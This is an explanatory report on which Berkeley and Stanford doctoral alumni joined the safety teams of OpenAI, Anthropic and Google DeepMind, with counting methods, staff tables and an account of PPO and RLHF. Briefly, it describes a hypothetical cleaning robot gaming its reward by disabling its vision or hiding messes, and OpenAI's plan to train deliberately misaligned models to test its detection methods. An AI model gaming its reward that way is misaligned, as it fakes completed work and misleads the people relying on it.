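# Berkeley and Stanford doctoral alumni on the safety and alignment teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

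## The labs' safety teams and the Berkeley and Stanford groups

People in the field call OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frontier labs because they train the most capable general AI models. Each lab employs safety researchers, whose stated work is to make those models do what people intend, find out what goes on inside them, or test them for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's first safety research jobs date from 2016. Some of the safety researchers at all three labs came from doctoral programmes at the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, both in the San Francisco Bay Area.

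No complete census records what share of the early safety staff trained at Berkeley and Stanford, or under which professors. The available evidence comes from staff announcements, the author lists of papers and the alumni pages of research groups, all of which are incomplete.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published in June 2016, set out five practical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour in machine learning systems. Three of its six authors listed their employer as Google Brain, an AI lab inside Google, and John Schulman listed OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt listed Stanford and Paul Christiano listed UC Berkeley. But Christiano also belonged to OpenAI, and his was one of two names on its post announcing the paper the same day, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). The paper gives Schulman's employer but not where he studied.

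### What safety staff do

Alignment is research on making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its developers reward it for an office free of messes, it might collect the reward without cleaning the office, either by disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes or by covering them with something it cannot see through.

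One widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) explained that researchers rely on human judgments because nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of "moral" or "honest". People compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the better one. Researchers train a second model, the reward predictor, to reproduce these judgments, then train the original model to produce outputs that the predictor scores highly. A typical alignment task is to run this process and check whether the result is what the people wanted.

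The loop depends on people telling good output from bad. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people won't be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than they are. Some alignment researchers therefore work on ways to help people judge. In a scheme that Irving called debate, two AI agents take turns arguing over a question, and a person decides which one said the most true and useful thing, with the winner gaining one point and the loser losing one.

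Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. It mostly involves matching activity in one part of the network to the network's inputs, outputs or other layers. Irving's example was GoogLeNet, a network that labels photographs. For a picture of a woman about to hit a punching bag, it gave a higher probability to the label "pole dancing" because a woman was standing next to the bag. The label alone doesn't reveal that reason, so interpretability researchers look for it inside the network. Irving said that for the time being researchers could only observe a network's reasoning, and that training bad reasoning away or removing it would come later.

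Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, preferably before release. According to *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a recruiting notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, was OpenAI's main team for evaluating and forecasting catastrophic risk. A typical evaluation tests whether a model would give real help to someone planning a biological attack. Researchers can also test the safety methods themselves. In 2023, for example, OpenAI planned to train misaligned models deliberately, to see whether its techniques detected them.

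### The teams, 2016 to 2026

The labs have renamed and rearranged these teams often. The main ones, roughly in order of their start:

- OpenAI's first safety researchers, from 2016. Brockman, in *Team update*, welcomed Christiano as a Berkeley doctoral student who had "written extensively about AI safety". Dario Amodei, previously at Google Brain, joined in July. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, heard from Amodei a year later that the safety team was still just the two of them, with a third person due in a few weeks, at a company of about 55. By April 2019 Irving could describe four subteams. Reflection worked on learning from human answers and Clarity on interpretability. Robustness studied whether a model keeps behaving well on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, and Foresight studied how neural networks change as they grow.
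- DeepMind's safety team, in existence by July 2017, when Amodei mentioned it in the same interview.
- Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams, from 2021. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were leaving for a new project. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of Anthropic, by Dario and Daniela Amodei and several others from OpenAI, to 2021.
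- Google DeepMind's safety and alignment group, from April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Anca Dragan, an associate professor at Berkeley, has served as its director.
- OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 to May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led it. OpenAI gave it four years to solve the alignment of systems much smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.
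- OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, September 2024 to early 2026, under Joshua Achiam, who had come to the company from Berkeley.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after forming it, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike complained publicly that his researchers had been struggling for computing power, and five people familiar with the team supported his account to Fortune (2024). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most economically valuable work) (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). On a team of 30, three or four people from one professor's group make up about a tenth.

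OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may not belong in a count of safety staff, despite its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees and that its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. That purpose is quite different from research on training models. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reported the team's breakup in February 2026.

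OpenAI rearranged its safety staff again that summer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. By mid-August Achiam had also left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, along with the company's denial. By both accounts, senior staff in separate areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, are now responsible for the team's work.

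Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research before leaving in 2021. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that oversees the company's safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Because people's roles change in this way, any statement that someone works on safety at one of these labs needs a date.

### The university groups

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) brings together Berkeley's AI groups. Its professors run their own labs within it, such as Dragan's InterACT Lab, which studies how robots and people work together. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, is a smaller Berkeley centre that studies AI safety.

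The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and BAIR overlap heavily. A September 2026 copy of CHAI's *Our People* page lists among its faculty Dragan, who helped found BAIR, and Pieter Abbeel, a BAIR professor who was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, is also BAIR's head of strategic outreach. The faculty list includes professors from Cornell, Michigan and Princeton too, so a CHAI affiliation is weak evidence that someone trained at Berkeley.

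The Stanford AI Lab is the home of AI research in Stanford's computer science department, roughly as BAIR is at Berkeley. The Stanford NLP Group works on natural language processing, or getting computers to handle human language. Its *People* page, in a copy from February 2025, lists students from linguistics, psychology, education and sociology. The statistics department awards its own doctorates, and some of its students do their research in machine learning groups elsewhere on campus. The NLP Group lists Kelvin Guu, for instance, among its doctoral alumni, with statistics as his department.

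Because of this mixing, this report keeps two tallies. The core count covers only BAIR groups and Stanford's computer science and statistics departments, and the wide count adds every other department.

The NLP Group's alumni list usually gives a person's later employer but seldom the team. Jesse Mu's entry places him on Anthropic's alignment team as of early 2025. The entries for Ananya Kumar and Eric Mitchell list only "OpenAI", which could mean safety work or general model building.

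### Doctorates, advisors and postdocs

An American doctorate in computer science commonly takes five or six years. Adam Gleave was a doctoral student at CHAI from 2017 to 2023. Students first take courses and then do research under an advisor, the professor who directs the work, often pays for it from research grants, and has to approve the dissertation. Sometimes two professors co-advise a student. Both can then fairly claim to have trained that person, so a tally by advisor can add up to more than the number of students.

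A postdoc is a researcher in a temporary job after the doctorate, usually under a professor at a different university. Ben Plaut earned his doctorate at Stanford under Ashish Goel and then became a postdoc with Russell at CHAI, so he counts toward both universities. Cameron Allen, another of Russell's postdocs, earned his doctorate at Brown. Berkeley contributed to his training, but less than if he had been a student there.

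Students can also take a leave of absence, perhaps to try a job, without giving up their place. Some never return, and published biographies are often vague about this. OpenAI's *Team update* of early 2017 introduced Bob McGrew, who joined to work on robotics, as a former "PhD candidate" at the Stanford AI Lab. A candidate has normally passed the qualifying exams but still has a dissertation to write, and it is unclear from the notice whether McGrew wrote his. The same update lists Christiano among the former interns who had joined full-time.

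Labs hired from doctoral programmes because the work is mostly research, which people usually learn to do during a doctorate. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that a doctorate in machine learning was the "most natural" way in. He added that people could switch from physics or computer science, and his own doctorate, from Princeton, was in physics. To test their aptitude, he recommended that people build a model from a recent paper and see how quickly they could get it working, which required no degree.

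Tom Brown is an early example of someone who entered the field apparently without a doctorate. He joined OpenAI in the same intake as McGrew, and the company's notice listed his studies at MIT and a start-up he had co-founded, but no doctorate. By July 2017 he had co-written, with Christiano, Leike, Amodei and two others at DeepMind, an early paper on learning from human preferences.

OpenAI also looked for researchers outside machine learning. Schemes such as debate depend on how well real people judge arguments. Testing this requires experiments on people, which few computer scientists know how to run. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, Irving advertised full-time research posts for people who could run them, after OpenAI researchers had helped to organise a workshop on the subject at Stanford.

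Steven Bills was a master's student in Stanford's NLP Group. Goldman names him among the AGI safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024, and the NLP Group's alumni list showed him at Anthropic by February 2025. He is in neither the core count nor the wide count, because both include only doctoral students and postdocs.

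## How to count where lab safety researchers trained

Any figure for Berkeley's or Stanford's share of the labs' safety researchers depends on decisions like the one that leaves out Steven Bills. On a team of ten, letting in one master's student would raise the share by ten percentage points. To keep such decisions the same from team to team, each count follows five steps:

1. Choose a roster, meaning a dated list of names such as a staff announcement or the authors of a paper.
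2. Remove anyone who wasn't on the safety staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at that date. The number left is the denominator.
3. Find out where each person was a doctoral student or postdoc, then work out the core count and the wide count, which takes in every department.
4. Write down the source of each fact and the date to which it applies.
5. Keep people of unknown background in the denominator, and give their number separately.

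The last step is to report the share as a range when some researchers' training is unknown. Suppose that on a roster of 20, five people trained at Berkeley or Stanford, 11 trained elsewhere and four have no public biography. The true share is then between 25% (5/20) and 45% (9/20). Dropping the four would give a single figure, 31% (5/16), but it would assume that they trained at Berkeley or Stanford at the same rate as the other 16, and they may not have. Someone who left a doctorate for a job has less reason to put a CV online than someone who hopes to become a professor.

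The second step takes the most judgement. John Schulman co-led OpenAI's post-training team from 2022 to 2024 and then worked on alignment at Anthropic, according to his profile at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Post-training turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, partly through RLHF, so it is both safety work and product development. A careful person could either include Schulman in a count of safety researchers for 2023 or leave him out.

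### Four kinds of source

Staff announcements are the most direct evidence, because the employer names the person and often mentions what they studied. They help only with the early years, because OpenAI could announce new staff when it had a few dozen employees, but companies with thousands don't publicly introduce every new researcher. Even early announcements can be confusing. OpenAI said it had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* "along with researchers from Berkeley and Stanford", but the Berkeley researcher, Christiano, also belonged to OpenAI.

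For later years, paper bylines make a better roster. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines which kinds of safety research the three labs do. It covers 80 safety-relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were on a company's website or whose first author gave the company as an affiliation. Its method is a good model for counting people too, because it states its criteria, fixes the dates and puts the list online. It also keeps Google Brain separate from DeepMind until the 2023 merger, which matters for anyone who worked at Google before then.

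The first-author rule, though, wrongly includes some people and leaves out others when it is used to count staff. An OpenAI paper may list as its fifth author a Berkeley student who never worked at OpenAI. An OpenAI researcher who helped with a Berkeley student's paper is left out, unless OpenAI put that paper on its own site. Anyone counting staff has to check each author's affiliation separately.

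Author lists also omit staff who don't publish. Delaney and colleagues called the missing work "potentially a significant limitation", because labs may withhold results that would help competitors and researchers may not bother to write up others. Secrecy probably varies by subject. They considered interpretability research fairly unproblematic to publish, but thought some robustness research was safer kept private because it could show attackers how to get past a model's defences. Interpretability made up 24% of their 80 papers and robustness 13%, but the labs' staff may be more evenly split. If so, author lists would overstate the importance of a university that trained mostly interpretability researchers.

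Databases of papers have gaps too. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the output of five companies and six universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. They started from OpenAlex, an open database, but it had no Anthropic papers, so they collected those from the company's website. Their data also seems to lack the full version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Its author list is one of the more useful rosters of RLHF researchers, and a count based on the database alone would miss it. Delaney and colleagues also missed relevant work, because of faulty code, and corrected their paper in September 2024.

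Research groups' alumni pages are good evidence of who studied where, but the jobs on them go out of date. The February 2025 copy of the Stanford NLP Group's page lists Sam Bowman as an associate professor at New York University, although he was doing safety research at Anthropic by then. It lists Thang Luong at Google Brain, which had merged with DeepMind 22 months earlier. It gives no employer for at least ten other former doctoral students.

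Profiles scraped from public web pages are the easiest to search and the least reliable. LLMpeople, an online atlas of AI researchers, lists Jacob Steinhardt under Anthropic, apparently because he co-wrote some of the company's interpretability research. The same entry describes him as a Berkeley professor and the head of Transluce, a non-profit lab he founded. A December 2025 copy of *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography on the site of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, lists the same two posts. It also mentions a past postdoc at OpenAI, but nothing at Anthropic.

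The atlas lumps together different degrees as well as different jobs. A search for Stanford people at OpenAI returns Sandhini Agarwal, who was a Stanford undergraduate from 2015 to 2019 and so belongs in neither count. Tom Henighan has two entries, one under Anthropic and one under OpenAI, so a program adding up rows would count him twice. Only the OpenAI entry makes clear that he finished his Stanford doctorate, which was in physics and would put him in the wide count.

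A page with a recent date can still be out of date. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*, reported in February 2025 that Schulman had left Anthropic. His Stanford HAI profile still listed him there a month later. LLMpeople's *John Schulman*, last reviewed in March 2026, lists him at OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic, so the newest page is the most outdated. Both profiles agree that he earned his doctorate at Berkeley. Degrees don't change, so an old page is good enough for the third step, but a current job needs a recent source.

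### The six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is a convenient test case because it has only six authors, all with public biographies. The table lists them as early safety researchers, wherever they worked at the time.

| Author | Affiliation on the paper | Training | Core count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Doctorate at Princeton, postdoc at Stanford's medical school | No | Yes |
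| Chris Olah | Google Brain | About a year of undergraduate study at Toronto | No | No |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Doctorate in computer science at Stanford | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | Doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, outside BAIR's groups | No | Yes |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | Doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, in a BAIR group | Yes | Yes |
| Dandelion (Dan) Mané | Google Brain | Bachelor's degree at Chicago | No | No |

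The core count is two of six, or 33%. The wide count is four of six, or 67%.

Four of the authors are easy to classify. Steinhardt's advisor was Percy Liang, a computer science professor at Stanford. Schulman's advisor was Pieter Abbeel of BAIR, according to an interview with Schulman in Local News Matters. Fortune (2026) reported that Olah dropped out of a mathematics degree and later started at Google Brain as an intern. Dandelion Mane's staff page at Protocol Labs, a later employer, lists a degree in philosophy and no doctorate.

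Dario Amodei is in the wide count because of his postdoc, which he did at the Stanford University School of Medicine after a doctorate in biophysics, according to his website. The Hertz Foundation, whose fellowship he held at Princeton, says he used mass spectrometry at Stanford to study the proteins in cells and look for signs of cancer. The postdoc connects him to Stanford, but it would be a stretch to credit the university with training him in AI.

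Christiano is harder to classify. He earned a Berkeley doctorate in computer science with the dissertation *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017). His committee chair, Umesh Vazirani, is a theoretical computer scientist whose group isn't part of BAIR, so under the rules Christiano belongs only in the wide count. But online learning is a branch of machine learning theory, and another committee member, Peter Bartlett, is a machine learning researcher, so someone else could reasonably put Christiano in the core count.

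The core count covers all of Stanford's computer science department but only the AI groups at Berkeley, so it slightly favours Stanford. Christiano, for example, would be included if he had written the same dissertation at Stanford. A direct comparison of the two universities should therefore give the wide count as well.

Moving Christiano into the core count would raise it from two of six to three of six. Each person accounts for 17 percentage points on a roster of six and about three on a roster of 30. OpenAI's safety team had two members in July 2017, so each accounted for 50. A percentage means very little for a team that small, and giving the names is more useful.

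Applying the second step changes these figures again. In June 2016 Steinhardt was at Stanford, while Amodei, Olah and Mané were at Google Brain, which wasn't yet part of Google DeepMind. That leaves Schulman and Christiano, with a core count of one in two and a wide count of two in two. Including Schulman also means counting his work on reinforcement learning as safety research. The paper is good evidence that people from both universities worked on AI safety early, but poor evidence of whom the labs hired.

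### People with two affiliations

Ben Plaut has a Stanford doctorate and a Berkeley postdoc, so he would add one person to each university's total, and adding the totals would count him twice. Fractional credit avoids this by counting him as half a person at each university. A student with two advisors likewise counts as half a student for each advisor.

Strauss and colleagues used fractional credit for papers. If two of a paper's four authors were from OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half the paper and half its citations. This reduced the universities' total for all papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) from 6,104 to 3,578, and the companies' from 2,157 to 1,527. The universities' total fell by a larger fraction, which suggests that they co-wrote more of their papers with outsiders.

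By that method, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would be credited half to Google Brain and one-sixth each to OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. But Strauss and colleagues allowed each author only one affiliation, which doesn't fit Christiano well. If he counts as half OpenAI and half Berkeley, OpenAI's share rises to a quarter and Berkeley's falls to a twelfth.

Of the six authors, only Amodei has a split training background. Crediting half of his training to Princeton lowers the wide count from 4 to 3.5, or from 67% to 58%. Equal halves are crude because a doctorate usually lasts longer than a postdoc and shapes a researcher more. Weighting by years would be more precise, but published biographies often leave out the dates. Readers can also check whole counts by name more easily, so this report gives those first and uses fractions to compare universities or advisors whose totals overlap.

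### Which share, and compared with what

In this subject, Berkeley's feeder share at a lab is the number of Berkeley alumni on the lab's safety staff divided by the size of that staff. Dividing the same number by the number of Berkeley alumni instead gives the share of alumni who went to that lab.

An alumni page can show what share of a group's graduates joined a lab, but not what share of the lab's safety staff came from the group, because it lists nobody who trained elsewhere. The Stanford NLP Group's page of February 2025 placed three of the group's nearly 90 former doctoral students at Anthropic, or about 3%. Correcting Bowman's entry makes that four, or nearly 5%. Rankings of universities by how many of their graduates work at a lab don't show where its safety staff trained either, because they count the whole workforce, including engineers and salespeople.

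Even an accurate feeder share is hard to interpret without a base rate, the fraction of all relevant doctorates that a university awards. If labs picked people with doctorates at random, the feeder share among those hires would roughly equal the base rate. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, runs an annual census of new research doctorates. *New Data, Rankings* (Price, 2016) reprinted its table for 2015, and The Chronicle of Higher Education published the one for 2016–17. The figures for 2023 come from the agency's tables, and those for 2024 from its *Top 20 doctorate-granting institutions ranked by total number of research doctorate recipients*.

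| Year | Field | Berkeley | Stanford | All US universities | Berkeley and Stanford together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Mathematics and computer science | 62 | 54 | 3,825 | 3.0% |
| 2016–17 | Mathematics and computer science | 61 | 84 | 3,843 | 3.8% |
| 2023 | Computer science | 50 | 53 | 2,297 | 4.5% |
| 2024 | Computer science | 44 | 55 | 2,595 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | Mathematics and statistics | 39 | 29 | 2,004 | 3.4% |

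Berkeley and Stanford together award about 3% to 4.5% of these doctorates. If hiring were random, a team of 30 people with American doctorates in these fields would include about one Berkeley or Stanford graduate, so six would be roughly five times the expected number. Size alone would favour other universities such as MIT, which awarded 85 computer science doctorates in 2024, more than either Berkeley or Stanford.

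Figures for a single year are unreliable for this comparison. Stanford's figure rose from 54 to 84 between the first two rows, and a team's members finished their doctorates in many different years. The agency also changed how it classifies fields in 2021, so the early and late rows aren't strictly comparable.

The base rate also has to match the people it is compared with. It covers only finished doctorates from American universities, while the core and wide counts include postdocs and people who left without a degree. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has six authors, but a matching count leaves out Olah and Mané and ignores Amodei's postdoc. Three of the remaining four have doctorates from Berkeley or Stanford, against a base rate of 3% in 2015. That is about 25 times the expected share, but four people are too few to make the multiple meaningful, and co-authors often already know one another.

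For larger teams, the main weakness is that the tables don't separate machine learning from the rest of computer science. Berkeley and Stanford have unusually large AI groups, so their share of machine learning doctorates is probably well above 4%, and multiples based on the whole field exaggerate how far the labs favoured them. Leaving out foreign doctorates has the opposite effect. DeepMind started in London, and including European universities in the base rate would lower Berkeley's and Stanford's share and raise the multiples.

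## Berkeley reinforcement learning students on OpenAI's founding staff, 2015 to 2017

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, acting, receiving a numerical score called a reward, and changing to increase that reward. Several of OpenAI's first researchers learned the method in the lab of Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who works on robot learning. The lab was mostly not an early source of safety staff, even though RLHF is a kind of reinforcement learning. Abbeel's students went to OpenAI to build learning algorithms and robots, and the one who led its alignment work did so more than eight years after helping to found the company.

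### The staff announcements

OpenAI (2015) announced its launch on 11 December 2015 with nine technical staff. Ilya Sutskever was research director and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. The other seven were John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy, Wojciech Zaremba, Durk Kingma, Trevor Blackwell, Pamela Vagata and Vicki Cheung. It also had five advisers: Abbeel, Sergey Levine, Yoshua Bengio, Alan Kay and Vishal Sikka. Levine had been a postdoc in Abbeel's Berkeley group.

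The founders had settled on reinforcement learning before the launch. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman recalled writing down a three-point technical plan in November 2015: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), and gradually learn more complicated things. This plan gave OpenAI good reason to hire Abbeel's students, whether or not it cared about safety.

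The launch announcement did not mention a safety team or give anyone a safety job. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted the text that day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. In that copy, the founders wanted AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the sentence on OpenAI's website now ends with "as possible".

In early 2016, OpenAI's blog post *Team++* announced four permanent researchers and seven people joining for the summer. The summer group included Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, two of Abbeel's doctoral students. They had already founded a start-up together, and Duan had recently been a teaching assistant for Berkeley's course on deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. The group also included Jonathan Ho, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who was working on imitation learning, in which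 a program learns by copying examples of good behaviour.

OpenAI introduced Jie Tang, an engineer from Dropbox, in another update that year. Brockman wrote that Tang had earlier worked in Abbeel's lab on autonomous helicopters and programs that play the video game StarCraft. Then Abbeel took leave from Berkeley to join full-time. Sutskever announced that they would try to combine reinforcement learning with unsupervised learning, which he hoped would fix basic limitations in existing algorithms. In August, OpenAI added Dario Amodei and four others, including Filip Wolski, a former high-frequency trader.

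According to Brockman, the company had 45 people by January 2017. He named 15 new arrivals and seven former interns who had joined the permanent staff, including Chen, Duan and Ho. The announcements together list 47 permanent staff, two more than his figure. Perhaps two people had left by then, but the posts don't report departures. The counts below use all 47.

OpenAI's posts mention doctoral study for only some of these people. Most of the remaining information comes from theses and published biographies. The table leaves out anyone with no known doctoral study, such as Brockman, who left university to join Stripe. "Wide only" marks people who are in the wide count but not the core count.

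| Name | Announced as permanent | Doctoral study | Advisor | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Launch | Toronto, then a short Stanford postdoc | Geoffrey Hinton; Andrew Ng for the postdoc | Core |
| Trevor Blackwell | Launch | Harvard | H. T. Kung | Neither |
| Andrej Karpathy | Launch | Stanford | Fei-Fei Li | Core |
| Durk Kingma | Launch | Amsterdam | Max Welling | Neither |
| John Schulman | Launch | Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel | Core |
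| Wojciech Zaremba | Launch | New York University | Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun | Neither |
| Yura Burda | 2016 | Toronto (mathematics) | Askold Khovanskii | Neither |
| Ian Goodfellow | 2016 | Montréal | Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville | Neither |
| Tim Salimans | 2016 | Erasmus University Rotterdam | Unclear | Neither |
| Marcin Andrychowicz | 2016 | Warsaw | Stefan Dziembowski | Neither |
| Jie Tang | 2016 | Berkeley, degree unclear | Worked in Abbeel's lab | Unclear |
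| Pieter Abbeel | 2016 | Stanford | Andrew Ng | Core |
| Dario Amodei | 2016 | Princeton, then a Stanford postdoc | Michael Berry and William Bialek at Princeton | Wide only |
| Ankur Handa | January 2017 | Imperial College London | Andrew Davison | Neither |
| Bob McGrew | January 2017 | Stanford, degree unclear | Unclear | Core |
| Jakub Pachocki | January 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | Gary Miller | Neither |
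| Peter Welinder | January 2017 | Caltech | Pietro Perona | Neither |
| Paul Christiano | January 2017 | Berkeley | Umesh Vazirani | Wide only |
| Peter Chen | January 2017 | Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel | Core |
| Rocky Duan | January 2017 | Berkeley | Pieter Abbeel | Core |
| Jonathan Ho | January 2017 | Stanford, later Berkeley | Abbeel at Berkeley | Core |
| Rein Houthooft | January 2017 | Ghent | Filip De Turck | Neither |

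At launch, the core and wide counts were both three of nine, or 33%. One of the three is Sutskever, who meets the rule for postdocs but spent only about two months of 2012 at Stanford, after doing the work in Toronto that made his name. Without him, the figure falls to two of nine, or 22%.

In January 2017 the core count was eight of 47, or 17%, and the wide count was ten, or 21%. If Tang was a doctoral student at Berkeley, the shares rise to 19% and 23%. Both shares were lower than at launch, largely because OpenAI had hired many engineers and a few people for jobs such as communications and office support. The core count was 38% of the 21 people who had certainly been doctoral students, and the wide count was 48%.

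The base rate counts only American doctorates. By January 2017, eight people in the table had finished one, three of them (Karpathy, Schulman and Abbeel) at Berkeley or Stanford. That is roughly ten times the share expected from random hiring, though in a group this small, one different hire would change the multiple a lot.

Five of the core group came from Stanford and three from Berkeley. The Stanford five had studied there at different times and under several professors, whereas Abbeel advised all three from Berkeley, Schulman, Chen and Duan. Tang had also worked for Abbeel, and Ho later moved to Berkeley and finished his doctorate with him. Including Abbeel, at least six of the company's 47 named staff (13%) belonged to his lab at some point.

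### John Schulman's route from neuroscience to OpenAI

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and came to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience. New students in that programme rotate through several labs before choosing one, and Schulman's last rotation was in Abbeel's lab. In a 2023 interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he recalled liking the lab's work on helicopter control and on robots that fold towels. He was soon spending all his time there, so he asked to transfer to electrical engineering and computer sciences.

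One of Schulman's early projects was teaching a robot to tie knots. The lab wanted to automate surgical stitching but had no surgical robot, so it used a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. He came to think that such methods would never do anything very sophisticated, because each demonstration needed so much engineering. Other researchers were then getting good results in computer vision by training large neural networks on a lot of data. Schulman wondered how to do the same for robots and decided that reinforcement learning was the answer.

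He co-founded OpenAI shortly before finishing his doctorate. He told Manke that he wanted to do AI research and that the company was already thinking about artificial general intelligence, which "seemed crazy" to talk about in 2015. He wanted to work somewhere people could discuss it. He didn't mention safety in that answer, although some of the other founders were clearly thinking about it.

### Trust regions and clipping

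Schulman's best-known contribution from this period is a pair of algorithms for training a policy, the rule a program uses to choose its actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in the current situation, called the state, and assigns a probability to each possible action. After the program has acted for a while and recorded the results, a policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers it for those that turned out worse. An action's advantage is how much better it did than the policy's average in the same state.

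The hard part is deciding how far to change the policy each time. The records come from the old policy, so they are a poor guide to what would happen under a very different one. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, a bad step also affects the training data, because the damaged policy collects the next batch. The new data may never include the good actions from which the policy could recover.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization*, or TRPO (2015), deals with this by limiting how much each update can change the policy. Schulman wrote it at Berkeley with Levine, Philipp Moritz, Michael Jordan and Abbeel. Three of the five appeared in OpenAI's launch announcement ten months later as staff or advisers. At each update, TRPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated advantage among those close to the old one. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when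 two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. To stay within the limit, the algorithm has to estimate how the divergence curves as the network's weights change, which makes it fairly complicated to program and awkward to use with some kinds of network.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaced the limit with a simpler device. This method, PPO, chooses the network's weights to maximise the following quantity:

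L(θ) = E{ min( rₜ(θ) · Aₜ , clip(rₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) }

Here θ stands for the weights and t for one recorded decision. Aₜ is the estimated advantage of the action taken at t, and E is the average over all recorded decisions. The ratio rₜ(θ) is the probability that the new policy gives that action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it, so it starts at 1. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and moves any value outside that range to the nearer end. The best setting in the paper's tests was ε = 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2.

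Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.25 and the action's advantage was 2. The ratio starts at 1, so this decision contributes 1 × 2 = 2. Raising the probability to 0.28 makes the ratio 1.12 and the contribution 2.24, so training keeps raising the probability. If the next step takes it to 0.35, the ratio is 1.4, the unclipped product is 2.8 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller, 2.4. The contribution stays at 2.4 for any probability above 0.30, so this decision gives training no reason to raise the probability past that point.

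Taking the smaller product matters when an update makes things worse. Suppose the advantage was −2 instead, and the probability still rose to 0.35 as a side effect of changes that helped elsewhere. The unclipped product is −2.8 and the clipped one is −2.4, so PPO again takes the smaller, −2.8. That product rises as the probability falls, so training pushes the probability back down. If PPO used only the clipped product, the contribution wouldn't change with the probability, and the mistake would stay.

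PPO removes the incentive for further change but doesn't strictly prevent a large one, as the jump to 0.35 shows. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that much of PPO's performance advantage over TRPO came from code details that had little to do with clipping. Still, PPO was easy to program and worked well on many tasks, and by July 2017 OpenAI was describing it as its default reinforcement learning algorithm.

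### How PPO reached RLHF

When researchers apply PPO to a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and an action is the choice of the next word or part of a word. A reward predictor scores the finished answer. Generating text is slow, so it helps that PPO can train on each batch several times before the model has to generate more. PPO also runs on the gradient-based software researchers already use to train language models, without TRPO's extra calculations.

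Small updates are useful for another reason. The reward predictor has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores mean little for text unlike those. But PPO measures each change only from the previous batch, and hundreds of small changes can add up to a large one. OpenAI's researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting from the model they started with:

total reward = predictor's score − β · log( probability under the current model ÷ probability under the original model )

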